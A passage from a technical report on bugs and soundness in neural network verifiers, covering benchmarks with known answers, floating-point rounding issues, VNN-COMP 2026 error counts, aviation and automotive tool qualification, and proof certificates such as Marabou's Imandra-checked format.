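PyRAT's clean result is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because a test cannot expose a bug if the tool runs out of time before answering. On the ordinary problems for the simplest convolutional networks, PyRAT proved 25 per cent of the properties. α,β-CROWN and the 2024 version of Marabou each proved 45 per cent, so they had more chances to give a wrong answer.

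SoundnessBench joined VNN-COMP in 2025 in a weaker form. Every instance had a counterexample, as the benchmark's description disclosed (Kaulen and colleagues reproduce it). A developer who read the description could have made a tool never report a proof on this benchmark. The 2026 version had 60 properties, some true and some with counterexamples, and six tools proved 11 or more of them. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples and vibecheck found 39, so many of the planted counterexamples are no longer well hidden. The benchmark will need new networks as attacks improve.

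### Logic formulas as networks

SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, encodes logic formulas as networks. He generated 50 formulas that have a solution, meaning an assignment of true and false to the variables that satisfies the formula, and 50 that have none. A network's property is false exactly when its formula has a solution, so the right answer is known from the start.

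The formulas have between 2 and 100 variables. A network for v variables and c clauses has v inputs, c + 2v hidden units and two outputs. One encoding of this size works as follows for the formula "(a or b) and (not a or not b)", where 1 stands for true and 0 for false:

y1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

y2 = a − ReLU(2a − 1) + b − ReLU(2b − 1)

Each ReLU in y1 represents one clause and equals 1 when that clause is false, so y1 reaches 1 only if both clauses are true. But the verifier allows a and b to be any numbers from 0 to 1, so a = b = 0.5 would also give y1 = 1. The second output, y2, rules this out, because a − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 only when a is 0 or 1. A counterexample must have y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0, which leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two solutions of the formula. Adding the clauses "a or not b" and "b or not a" would rule out both solutions, and the property would then hold.

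In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 instances correctly. An AI model wrote vibecheck's code, and this result is better evidence that the code works correctly than agreement with other tools would be. SuperSimple settled 65 instances and received 14 penalties. It uses the same auto_LiRPA library as α,β-CROWN, so its proofs were probably correct. The penalties more likely arose because its attack stopped at inputs such as 0.999, which are not valid solutions.

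The organisers did not yet score tools against the known answers. Ladner and colleagues say they will explore doing so, which would let them penalise a false proof even if every tool missed the counterexample.

### Networks that are robust by construction

SoundnessBench uses planted mistakes to test whether a tool reports false proofs. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues set out to create hard problems whose properties are true. Their framework, VeriStress-GT, appeared that May and has nine ways of building networks that predict the same class throughout a region of inputs.

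One of them resembles the small network from earlier. It uses pairs of units which, for a single input x between −1 and 1, could be

h1 = ReLU(0.1 + x) and h2 = ReLU(0.1 − x).

Each unit in a pair is on for some inputs and off for others. The two can't both be 0, because 0.1 + x and 0.1 − x always add up to 0.2, so the larger one is at least 0.1. A verifier that bounds the units separately still has to allow for both being 0. The network takes the larger value from each pair, then uses the smallest of these as the score of the correct class. All other classes score 0, so the correct class always wins by at least 0.1. More pairs or a smaller margin make the problem harder without changing the answer.

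Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 problems, with ten minutes for each on a machine without a GPU:

| Verifier | Proved | False counterexamples | Timed out or unknown | Failed or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false counterexamples to numerical tolerances. For one group of problems, they used a MILP to find the smallest change that would alter the network's answer, then ran the verifiers on a slightly smaller region, for example 99.9 per cent of that size. Several tools reported a counterexample where none exists.

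These 225 problems can't expose a false proof, since a program that always answered "proved" would be right on all of them. The researchers therefore also built some networks with regions slightly too large, so that a counterexample had to exist, and found a more serious bug. A classifier can fail if any wrong class can overtake the correct one, so a verifier has to check every wrong class. One popular open-source verifier checked each class in turn but apparently returned only the last result. If class 2 could overtake the correct class but class 3, checked last, could not, it reported the property as proved. The bug appeared only when the tool used a MILP step before its main search.

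The verifier's developers reviewed and approved a fix that Troxell and colleagues proposed. The verifier is not named because the paper was under anonymous review, so anyone with an older copy of one of these tools cannot tell from the paper whether that copy needs the fix.

Some of the known answers are less certain than others. For the 22 problems with polynomial networks, Troxell and colleagues searched for a violation from 50 random starting points and accepted the network if they found none. This is strong evidence that no violation exists, but does not prove it. The exact-radius problems depend on a MILP solver, which has its own tolerances.

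### Rounding and tolerances

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of a property that can be proved for real numbers but fails when a computer rounds. Over the real numbers, the SoftSign function, x/(|x| + 1), never decreases as x increases. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller result, about 0.93749994.

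A small solver tolerance can cause a much larger error when bounds are loose. In the MILP encoding of a ReLU with upper bound u, the constraint h ≤ ua forces the output h to 0 when the binary variable a is 0. If a solver accepts a = 0.000001 as 0, the error is negligible when u is 1, but if loose bounds have made u a million, h can be 1 when the unit should be off.

Researchers knew about such problems before any of these benchmarks existed. In 2021 Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker could fool a verifier by exploiting numerical weaknesses in its MILP solver. That year Jia and Rinard described an attack that works when the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. Verifiers based on carefully rounded bound propagation seemed safe from the solver problem.

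*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) argues that careful rounding isn't enough. It distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the network as a mathematical function, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as a particular computer runs it. The two can differ because the order of additions affects the computer's result. In 64-bit arithmetic, 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1, but if the computer adds the 1 to 2⁵³ first, rounding removes it and the result is 0. A verifier that adds in the first order can correctly prove that the exact sum is 1, but a computer that adds in the other order will output 0. GPUs split long sums among many processors, and the order may change from one run to the next.

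Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers on networks designed to behave differently in a particular deployment environment, and all of them were vulnerable. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because the deployed network would still round its results. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding error has a known limit, as a possible solution.

This matters most when someone has a motive to tamper with a network. It doesn't show how often rounding invalidates proofs about ordinary networks. Manino and colleagues write that the discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many proofs, but the works they cite for this claim also concern deliberate attacks.

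Another way to deal with rounding is to verify the program that runs the network. Manino and colleagues tested eight general verifiers for C programs on 912 pieces of neural network code, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. They knew the right answers from how they had built the code or from trying every input, which is feasible for a function of one 32-bit number because it has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11 per cent of the problems and a wrong one for 3 per cent, so roughly one in five of the answers they gave was wrong. For now, a specialised verifier with a known gap in how it handles rounding is more useful than a general one that handles rounding but is so often wrong.

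### Checking a counterexample

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is real. Until 2026, VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another got credit for a "counterexample" just outside the specified region.

The organisers tightened the rule in 2026. The input must now satisfy the specification exactly. They run the network on it and compare the output with the specification:

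- If the output breaks the specification exactly, the tool gets full points, and any tool that reported a proof receives a penalty.
- If the output misses by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but nobody else receives a penalty.
- If it misses by more, the tool that submitted the counterexample receives the penalty.

In the middle case, contradictory answers can both earn points. Suppose the specification for the small network, whose output y is |x|, requires y to stay below 1.00005. The property holds because y never exceeds 1, so a tool that proves it gets 10 points. A tool that submits x = 1 as a counterexample also gets 10 points, because the output there is only 0.00005 below the limit.

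Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since the results in borderline cases still depend on the software and machine that run the network. A false proof will also go undetected if the only counterexamples anyone finds fall within the tolerance.

### Wrong answers in 2026

The competition's error counts combine wrong results with missing or invalid counterexamples:

| Tool | Count | Where they occurred |
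|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a benchmark of distorted handwritten digits |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on cGAN |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

Vibecheck, PyRAT, NNV, n2v and Bright had no errors. α,β-CROWN and CORA had one each, both on benchmarks designed to test correctness. Those benchmarks together make up less than 5 per cent of the regular track.

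David Shriver blames a bug in Agate's counterexample output for part of its result, and such a bug is consistent with most of Agate's penalties. On safeNLP, for example, Agate had 661 penalties, and the best tools found 662 counterexamples. But the bug can't explain at least 14 penalties on three other benchmarks, because α,β-CROWN proved those properties, so there should have been no real counterexample to write out incorrectly. Those penalties may be due to rounding or to Agate's file reader, which did not yet support strict inequalities.

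NeuralSAT's 94 penalties are more worrying because people already use the tool. They may come from badly written counterexamples, as some of its lost points did in 2024, or from false proofs, and the published totals don't distinguish the two. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in those 94 cases, it would have finished third instead of fourth. Someone choosing a verifier would need to examine the individual result files, which the organisers have published, to judge how much the errors matter.

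### Which bugs developers fixed

Where researchers traced an error to its cause, the developers fixed it:

| Tool | Error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT | False proofs for some average-pooling layers | Fixed in auto_LiRPA; both tools adopted the fix |
| An unnamed open-source verifier | False proofs when a property had several alternatives | Fixed |
| Agate | Invalid counterexamples | Fixed, with more tests added |
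| Marabou | False proofs for tanh networks | Absent from the 2024 version; cause unknown |
| Marabou | False proofs for transformers | Cause unknown; the 2024 version can't read them |
| NeuralSAT and nnenum | Penalties in 2026 | No public explanation in the competition report |

These repairs needed someone to receive the bug report. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to auto_LiRPA's developers, and one change there corrected two verifiers. ERAN and OVAL may have nobody available to do the same. The published SoundnessBench and VeriStress-GT tests did not include ERAN, OVAL, VeriNet or MN-BaB, so the lack of reported bugs in these dormant or possibly dormant tools may only mean that nobody has looked for them.

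Archiving a verifier also preserves its bugs. Zhou and colleagues found the pooling error in the α,β-CROWN team's 2024 competition version, which anyone reproducing that year's results would want to use. The reproduction could match the published figures and still repeat false proofs on networks with overlapping pooling windows. A researcher should keep the old version for the comparison and check any surprising proof with the current one.

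Testing an old verifier on all 206 hidden counterexamples takes less than six hours with the original limit of 100 seconds per problem. Getting the tool to read the networks may be harder. If the test finds no errors, that result applies only to the layer types the tool could read and the problems it finished.

Developers can also look for bugs when they don't know the right answer. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks whether the resulting values fall within its computed bounds. If a unit's computed upper bound is 0.5 and a sample produces 0.9, the bound is wrong, even if the verifier's final answer is correct. Relusplitter, from NeuralSAT's group at George Mason University, rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. A verifier that proves a property of one network and finds a genuine counterexample for the other must contain an error. Some verifiers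 also produce proof certificates, which a separate program can check.

Publishing tests with known answers seems to help maintained tools improve. Manino and colleagues found that most of the C verifiers they followed improved dramatically on neural network code between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of their benchmark came out. The expanded version had a more moderate effect. They also tested releases of one verifier, ESBMC, going back to 2018, and found that its performance sometimes fell from one release to the next. A verifier that passes such a test therefore still needs to be retested after every update.

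## Using academic verifiers in safety certification

A manufacturer of aircraft, cars or industrial machinery has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that its products are safe. If part of the argument is a verifier's proof, a bug in the verifier could hide a dangerous fault in the network. Safety standards therefore require evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its intended use. Producing this evidence is called tool qualification, and university groups rarely have the time or any reason to do it. The manufacturer can do much of it instead, or can rely less on the verifier if the verifier outputs each proof in a form that a small, separate program can check.

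### What the standards require

In aviation, the main software standard is DO-178C, and its companion DO-330 covers tools. A tool needs qualification if it replaces, shortens or automates an activity that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output in another way. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. TQL-1 is for tools such as code generators, whose errors can end up in the aircraft. A verifier can only miss an error that is already there, so it falls into one of the two lowest levels:

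| Worst effect of a software failure | Proof replaces only the check that the verifier automates | Proof also justifies skipping other work |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic or hazardous (levels A and B) | TQL-5 | TQL-4 |
| Major or minor (levels C and D) | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The last column would apply if, for example, a manufacturer proved that an output stays within certain limits and then left out the code that would otherwise enforce those limits.

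At TQL-5, the user does most of the work: writing down what the tool must do, installing it and testing it in the environment where it will run. The developers don't have to provide design documents or source code. TQL-4 also requires evidence from the tool's development, such as documented requirements and tests against them. Few doctoral students write these. A qualification covers one project, and a team that reuses the tool on a later project has to show that the qualification still applies.

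DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, also requires the user to justify the method's soundness and its assumptions. SobolBox's sampling could not meet this requirement, however well it did in tests. Under DO-333, a proof can replace some tests, but the manufacturer still has to run the software on the computer used in flight. *Case Introduction* (2019), a slide presentation from the avionics company Collins Aerospace, also states that formal methods can eliminate some but not all testing.

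ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, assigns a software tool a confidence level based on whether a fault in the tool could introduce or miss an error, and how likely the rest of the development process is to catch the fault. The levels run from 1, which needs no qualification, to 3. A verifier whose proofs nobody checks would probably be at level 3, because it could miss a violation in an input region too small for road or random tests to hit. The standard offers four ways to qualify such a tool: a record of past use, an assessment of how its developers worked, validation by testing, and development under a safety standard. It recommends the last two most strongly for the most safety-critical functions. Academic verifiers aren't developed under safety standards, so a carmaker would in practice have to validate the tool itself.

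IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, sorts tools into three classes. A text editor for writing requirements is in T1. A verifier is in T2 because it can fail to reveal a defect, and a compiler is in T3 because it can introduce one. Users of a T2 tool need documentation of its behaviour, an assessment of how it could fail and how much they rely on it, and control over which version they use.

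### Evidence for one aircraft property

Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, describes how engineers from Collins Aerospace and Boeing used Marabou to analyse a neural network that steers an aircraft away from others. They confirmed that when two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its own aircraft away. They also found an unintended behaviour, in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

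This was a research study. Suppose, however, that a manufacturer wanted to use the first result as certification evidence in place of a large set of simulated encounters. It would need roughly the following:

| Evidence | What it means for this property | Can the verifier's developers supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for the tool | It reads this type of network correctly, and reports a proof only if the aircraft turns away for every allowed input | No; the manufacturer writes them |
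| Justification of soundness | An argument that the method never proves a false property, including the effect of rounding | Partly; papers usually give the argument for real numbers |
| Tests | Problems with known answers, on similar networks, run on the installed copy | Partly; public benchmarks help, but the manufacturer has to run them and add its own |
| Known problems | A list of open bugs, with a judgement on whether each affects this property | Partly; many groups list bugs publicly, but only someone who knows the application can judge them |
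| Version control | The exact versions of the verifier, its libraries, solver and driver | Mostly, for the verifier itself |
| Support over the product's life | Someone who can repair or rebuild the tool decades later | No |

Most of the tasks in the table are the manufacturer's, and an expert team could do them for an open-source verifier at TQL-5, so the tool's academic origin is not a fundamental obstacle. A closed-source verifier such as PyRAT could also be qualified this way, but the manufacturer would have to rely more on tests and on the developers' answers.

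Support is the hardest item because aircraft types stay in service for decades, and most of the verifiers that entered VNN-COMP before 2026 have already dropped out of it. In 2021, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues, from Imperial College London and Boeing, used the academic verifier Venus to analyse two of Boeing's networks. Venus last competed in VNN-COMP that year. If Boeing had made Venus part of a certification case, the company might soon have had to maintain the program itself.

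Bugs in a verifier are easier to manage while someone is still looking for them. For example, a manufacturer that had qualified α,β-CROWN's 2024 competition version would have needed to learn about the pooling bug in auto_LiRPA and check whether its network used the affected layers. But research groups usually announce fixes in a repository or a paper, and have no list of customers to warn.

Most users want regular updates, but with a qualified tool, each new version of the verifier, PyTorch or the GPU driver means assessing the change and possibly repeating the tests. The manufacturer therefore has good reason to freeze everything on one machine. That works until the machine fails or someone finds a bug, and then the manufacturer faces the same difficulties Moulton and colleagues had with VeriGauge.

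A manufacturer can also design the aircraft so that its safety depends less on the proof. In a flight demonstration that Cofer describes, a monitor compared the network's avoidance plan with the predicted path of the other aircraft and could switch to a conventional backup planner. If engineers can verify the monitor and the backup by ordinary means, a false proof about the network is less dangerous.

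### ForMuLA

The best-known attempt to connect neural network verification with certification is ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance), a joint study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace. Their April 2023 report covers a network that estimates the remaining life of a mechanical bearing in an aircraft. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground, so an error would be less dangerous than in a collision-avoidance system.

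The Collins team checked the quality of the data with statistical methods, then tried to prove the network's stability, robustness and monotonicity, and measured how well the tools performed on harder problems. Stability means that a small change in the input causes only a small change in the estimate. Monotonicity would require, for instance, that the estimated life doesn't rise as a sign of wear gets steadily worse.

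*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft* (Kirov, Rollini and colleagues, 2023) explains how Collins engineers handled the same application. They could not efficiently prove a property for all possible inputs at once, so they tried to prove it for a small region around each point in the test data. They used abstract interpretation for the proofs and simulations to search for violations. The paper cites Marabou, NNV and the paper behind Neurify among the existing tools.

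A set of local proofs like this is much stronger than a set of tests, because each proof covers infinitely many inputs. But the set doesn't cover the gaps between the regions. Kirov and colleagues leave to future work how closely the local properties approximate the global one.

EASA concludes in its summary of ForMuLA that formal methods can help to meet a set of its certification objectives for machine learning, but that the tools need further development in scalability and applicability. The study deliberately did not recommend any particular tool. Applicability was a concern because the study's network outputs a number rather than a class. Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) found in *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* that even α,β-CROWN needed modification for such a network.

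ForMuLA is now more than three years old, and verifiers have improved a great deal since. EASA planned to use ForMuLA's results in MLEAP, a research project it had launched in May 2022 with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis. EASA says that it used MLEAP's findings in its guidance on machine learning and that they will support its rulemaking.

Collins engineers have also continued working on the obstacles, one of which is that a verifier may search inputs that can never occur. Engineers commonly define the allowed region by giving each input its own range, as if the inputs were independent. If two sensors both read between 0 and 1 but never differ by more than 0.1, the usual region still includes the point (1, 0), and a verifier could report a counterexample there that no aircraft would ever encounter. Liu, in *Practical Formal Verification of Industrial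 Neural Networks in Aerospace*, points out that such counterexamples are meaningless for certification. He proposes using the convex hull of the data, the smallest region without dents that contains every data point, and says that leading verifiers can handle it directly. This approach needs good data, because a rare but possible input may lie outside the hull, and the proof would not cover it.

Clavière, also of Collins, describes a related use for networks with few inputs, all within known limits. The method repeatedly divides the input space and uses formal verification to bound the network's error on unseen inputs. Statistical bounds on this error hold only with a stated level of confidence.

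### Rules still in draft

Conventional software standards are poorly suited to neural networks. Under DO-178C, engineers trace each piece of code to a requirement and measure how much of the code their tests exercise. Cofer explains that neither practice helps with a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement and a few tests can exercise all the code without revealing unintended behaviour. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) attributes the problem to a shift from requirements-driven to data-driven development.

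EASA and the standards bodies have spent years writing something more suitable, and most of it is still in draft:

| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposed in November 2025 |
| EASA's second proposal | How those specifications apply in each area of aviation | Planned for 2026 |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Guidance, extended to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation | Proposed in June 2026; comments closed in August |
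| ED-324/ARP6983 | Development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning | Draft; due on 31 December 2026 |
| Supporting information and use cases for ED-324 | Explanation and examples | Drafts; due in June 2027 |

The dates for EASA's documents come from two sources, a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026) and the agency's call for comments on the Concept Paper (EASA, 2026). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* describes the plan for the second proposal. In September 2026, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements.

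EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing ED-324, which is called ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025 they planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed it as a draft, with the end of the year as the new target. The use cases have been delayed by about a year. Until these documents are final, a manufacturer has to agree with the authority, case by case, on what evidence will be enough. NASA (2024) lists relevant evidence for machine-learnt aircraft components, but its suggestions for combining it into a full safety argument are preliminary.

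The Boeing network was apparently trained by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. EASA's 2025 proposal covers only networks trained on fixed data, and reinforcement learning is to be added later. EUROCAE is writing a separate analysis, due in June 2027, of what ED-324 lacks for reinforcement learning.

Cofer's 2023 roadmap suggests two starting points for certification. The first is systems whose failure would have only minor effects, which manufacturers could test as black boxes. The second is small networks that take a few well-defined numerical inputs rather than images. Cofer considers certifying these networks possible even at the highest level of criticality, with formal methods as one way to show the absence of unintended behaviour. This suits academic verifiers, because they can verify networks with few inputs most thoroughly. A network that recognises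 runways in camera images is much harder to verify and certify.

### Buying support

A manufacturer that doesn't want to maintain a research tool can look for a supplier. MathWorks offers a verification library for its Deep Learning Toolbox, with functions that check robustness and bound a network's outputs. SafeIntelligence, whose founder led the group behind VeriNet, offers software for validating machine-learning models. According to project slides published by EASA, Numalis, MLEAP's commercial verification partner, has 23 staff and sells an online service that measures robustness, explains a model's behaviour and helps customers prepare for compliance. CEA-List also licenses PyRAT to companies.

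Paying for a tool can solve the support problem if the contract requires the supplier to keep the qualified version available, warn of newly found bugs and say which versions they affect. MathWorks sells kits of documents and tests that help customers qualify some of its conventional tools, but a kit for a code analyser doesn't cover a neural network verifier. A buyer should ask for equivalent material on the exact product and version. Small suppliers can close or change direction, so it would be sensible to have a third party hold the source code and release it if that happens.

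### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

Qualifying a verifier means gathering evidence about a large program that changes often. The alternative is to have the verifier write a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning, and to trust only the program that checks the certificate. EASA's paper for Asia-Pacific authorities supports this in principle, stating that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if its output is fully and independently verified. The passage isn't specifically about neural network verifiers, but DO-178C applies the same logic to tools in general.

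The small network from earlier shows what a certificate contains. The verifier has to prove that y stays below 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. In the half where x ≥ 0, the network computes y = x, so a counterexample would have to meet three conditions:

y = x, x ≤ 1 and y ≥ 1.5.

Moving everything to one side gives

x − y = 0, 1 − x ≥ 0 and y − 1.5 ≥ 0.

Now add the three left-hand sides:

(x − y) + (1 − x) + (y − 1.5) = −0.5.

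The sum of zero and two nonnegative numbers can't be negative, so the conditions contradict each other and this half contains no counterexample. In the other half, y = −x and x ≥ −1, and the same kind of sum gives −0.5.

Here each condition is added once. In larger problems the verifier first has to multiply the conditions by suitable numbers, and those multipliers are the certificate. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear conditions like these have no solution. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

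If a faulty verifier reported a proof that y stays below 0.8, the last condition would become y − 0.8 ≥ 0 and the sum would be 0.2. That is not a contradiction, so the checker would reject the certificate. No other multipliers would give a contradiction either, because x = 0.9 meets all the conditions. The check doesn't depend on what the fault is or who wrote the verifier, which makes certificates particularly useful for programs such as vibecheck, whose code came from an AI model.

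A checker must also confirm that the cases cover every allowed input. If the verifier splits on the two ReLUs instead of on x, there are four cases, because each ReLU can be on or off. Two of them are the halves above. In the other two, the ReLUs are both on or both off, so y is 0, which contradicts y ≥ 1.5. A certificate that left out one of the four cases would be invalid even if the sums for the other three were correct.

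### Marabou's certificates and the Imandra checker

Isac, Barrett and colleagues added certificates of this kind to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). Each certificate is a tree with the original problem at the root, a split at each branching point, and the multipliers for one contradiction at each end point. The checker compares the root with the original problem and then works through the tree. It also checks any lemmas (intermediate results that Marabou derived) against a fixed list of permitted rules.

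If rounding has led Marabou to a wrong conclusion, the check fails at that part of the tree and the user gets a warning. Isac and colleagues suggest giving the failed part to another proof-producing solver and inserting its proof into the tree. This is more useful than rejecting the whole result, because the rest of a long computation may be correct.

The original checker was a C++ program that used floating-point numbers, so users still had to trust its code and its rounding. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2025), Desmartin, Isac and colleagues rewrote it with exact arithmetic in Imandra, a programming language and system for proving theorems about programs. They also proved in Imandra that whenever the new checker accepts a certificate, the conditions at the root have no solution. Komendantskaya's *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025)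 describes the new checker as the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

Desmartin and colleagues tested it on two sets of problems, one about vehicles on curved paths that might collide and one about a robot's navigation:

| | Vehicle collisions | Robot navigation |
|---|---|---|
| ReLUs in the network | 137 | 32 |
| Certificates produced | 293 | 213 |
| Certificates under 5 MB, which they checked | 276 | 180 |
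| Marabou's average time to find the proof | 5.40 s | 5.62 s |
| Original checker's average time | 0.003 s | 0.03 s |
| Imandra checker's average time | 24.64 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted every certificate. The Imandra checker took more than four times as long as Marabou took to find the proof, and hundreds or thousands of times as long as the original checker. Desmartin and colleagues attribute the slowness mainly to exact arithmetic and to data structures they chose to simplify the soundness proof. Waiting 25 seconds is no problem in a certification project that lasts years. If the ratio held for harder problems, a proof that took Marabou a day to find would take nearly five days to check, which would still be acceptable for an important property.

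Size is a bigger limitation. The 5 MB limit excluded 50 of the 506 certificates, even though the problems had been chosen to be ones that Marabou could solve quickly. Even an ACAS Xu network has more than twice as many ReLUs as the larger of these two networks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes methods for shrinking certificates by removing lemmas that the final proof doesn't need. The best method made certificates 37 to 82 per cent smaller on average and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, while adding 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time. That is a good trade-off, but the number of cases still grows exponentially.

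For the experiment, Desmartin and colleagues also switched off the lemmas that Marabou uses to tighten bounds on ReLUs. Those lemmas are essential for larger problems. The Imandra checker can process them, but its soundness proof doesn't yet cover them, so the strongest guarantee applies only to a slower version of Marabou.

Marabou doesn't produce certificates for the approximations it uses on smooth functions such as tanh, so certificates would not have exposed its false proofs for tanh networks on SoundnessBench. Certificates could in principle catch errors like the one in auto_LiRPA's pooling layers, as long as the checker worked out the layer's equations from the network instead of copying them from the verifier.

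NeuralSAT's developers have also worked on a certificate format meant for more than one verifier. It records the tree of on-or-off choices without the multipliers, so the checker has to prove that each case is impossible. This makes the certificates smaller and easier for other tools to write, but the extra work for the checker means more code to trust.

*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) keeps the multipliers as exact fractions. For example, a multiplier of 1/3 isn't rounded to 0.3333333, which doesn't give exactly 1 when multiplied by three. The format doesn't depend on any particular solver, and it covers individual steps of bound propagation as well as final contradictions, so it could be useful for the GPU-based tools that now lead the competition.

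Developers have little immediate reason to add certificates to those tools. VNN-COMP requires evidence for a counterexample but none for a proof, so a team that added certificates would gain no points and might lose some if its tool ran more slowly. Komendantskaya warns that newer verifiers with probabilistic guarantees, which NNV and n2v can also give, will soon face the same lack of certification.

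### What a certificate leaves unproved

A valid certificate proves that a particular set of mathematical conditions has no solution. Whether the aircraft is safe also depends on several other things, most importantly the specification. If engineers set the dangerous distance at 2,750 metres when it should have been 3,500, the certificate would still be valid even though the property was inadequate. A specification can also omit a situation, as when the Boeing property about aircraft flying in the same direction leaves out oncoming traffic.

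The conditions also have to describe the right network. Marabou builds them from a network file and a property file, and the soundness theorem for the Imandra checker covers only what happens after that step. If the code that reads the network file misinterpreted a layer, Marabou would produce a valid certificate for a different network. Nobody can yet prove such code correct, because ONNX's operators have no formal definition. Cordeiro and colleagues mention an ONNX community working group that is preparing a stricter profile of the format for safety-related systems. VNN-LIB 2.0 has already made the property file less ambiguous.

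The computer in the aircraft may run the network with different rounding or on special hardware, and engineers sometimes compress a network before installing it. In the process that Cofer outlines for ED-324, developers verify the trained model first, then implement it and show that the implementation preserves its properties. A verifier can contribute to the first step, but the last step needs tests or a separate argument.

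The software around the network matters too. Cordeiro and colleagues describe an "embedding gap" between the quantities that engineers reason about and the numbers a network receives. If the flight computer supplied a distance in feet to a network that expects metres, the network would react as if the other aircraft were more than three times as far away as it is. The aircraft using the network could then turn away far too late, even though every certificate would still be valid.

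### Does a certificate outlive its verifier?

A certificate is a file of numbers, so it can still be checked long after the program that wrote it has stopped working. Checking an old Marabou certificate doesn't require installing Marabou, its version of Gurobi or a suitable GPU driver. The arithmetic will never change, so if no checker still runs, a competent programmer could write a new one from the published description, probably in days, or less with a coding agent.

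To interpret the multipliers, the programmer would still need the conditions they belong to, in the right order, and a record of which variable stands for which unit. VNN-COMP intends to drop VNN-LIB 1.0 in 2027, so a certificate whose property exists only in that version will eventually need a parser that someone has kept or rewritten. An engineer who wants the certificate to last should archive the network, the property, the full set of conditions, the checker's source code and a plain description of the format together.

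Rerunning the Imandra checker's soundness proof also requires Imandra, which comes from a company of the same name. Desmartin and colleagues say others could in principle repeat the work in systems such as Lean or Isabelle. A second checker in a different system would protect users if Imandra became unavailable, and would also be a useful test of the first.

A preserved certificate applies only to the network it was written for. Manufacturers retrain networks when they collect new data, change a sensor or find a fault, and the new weights need a new proof. An airline could keep flying with the old network under the old certificate, but the manufacturer would need a working verifier to certify an update. It could use a different verifier if that verifier writes certificates the approved checker accepts. A shared certificate format would make the replacement much easier, because the manufacturer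 could keep the small checker it had qualified and replace the large verifier whenever its developers stopped maintaining it.
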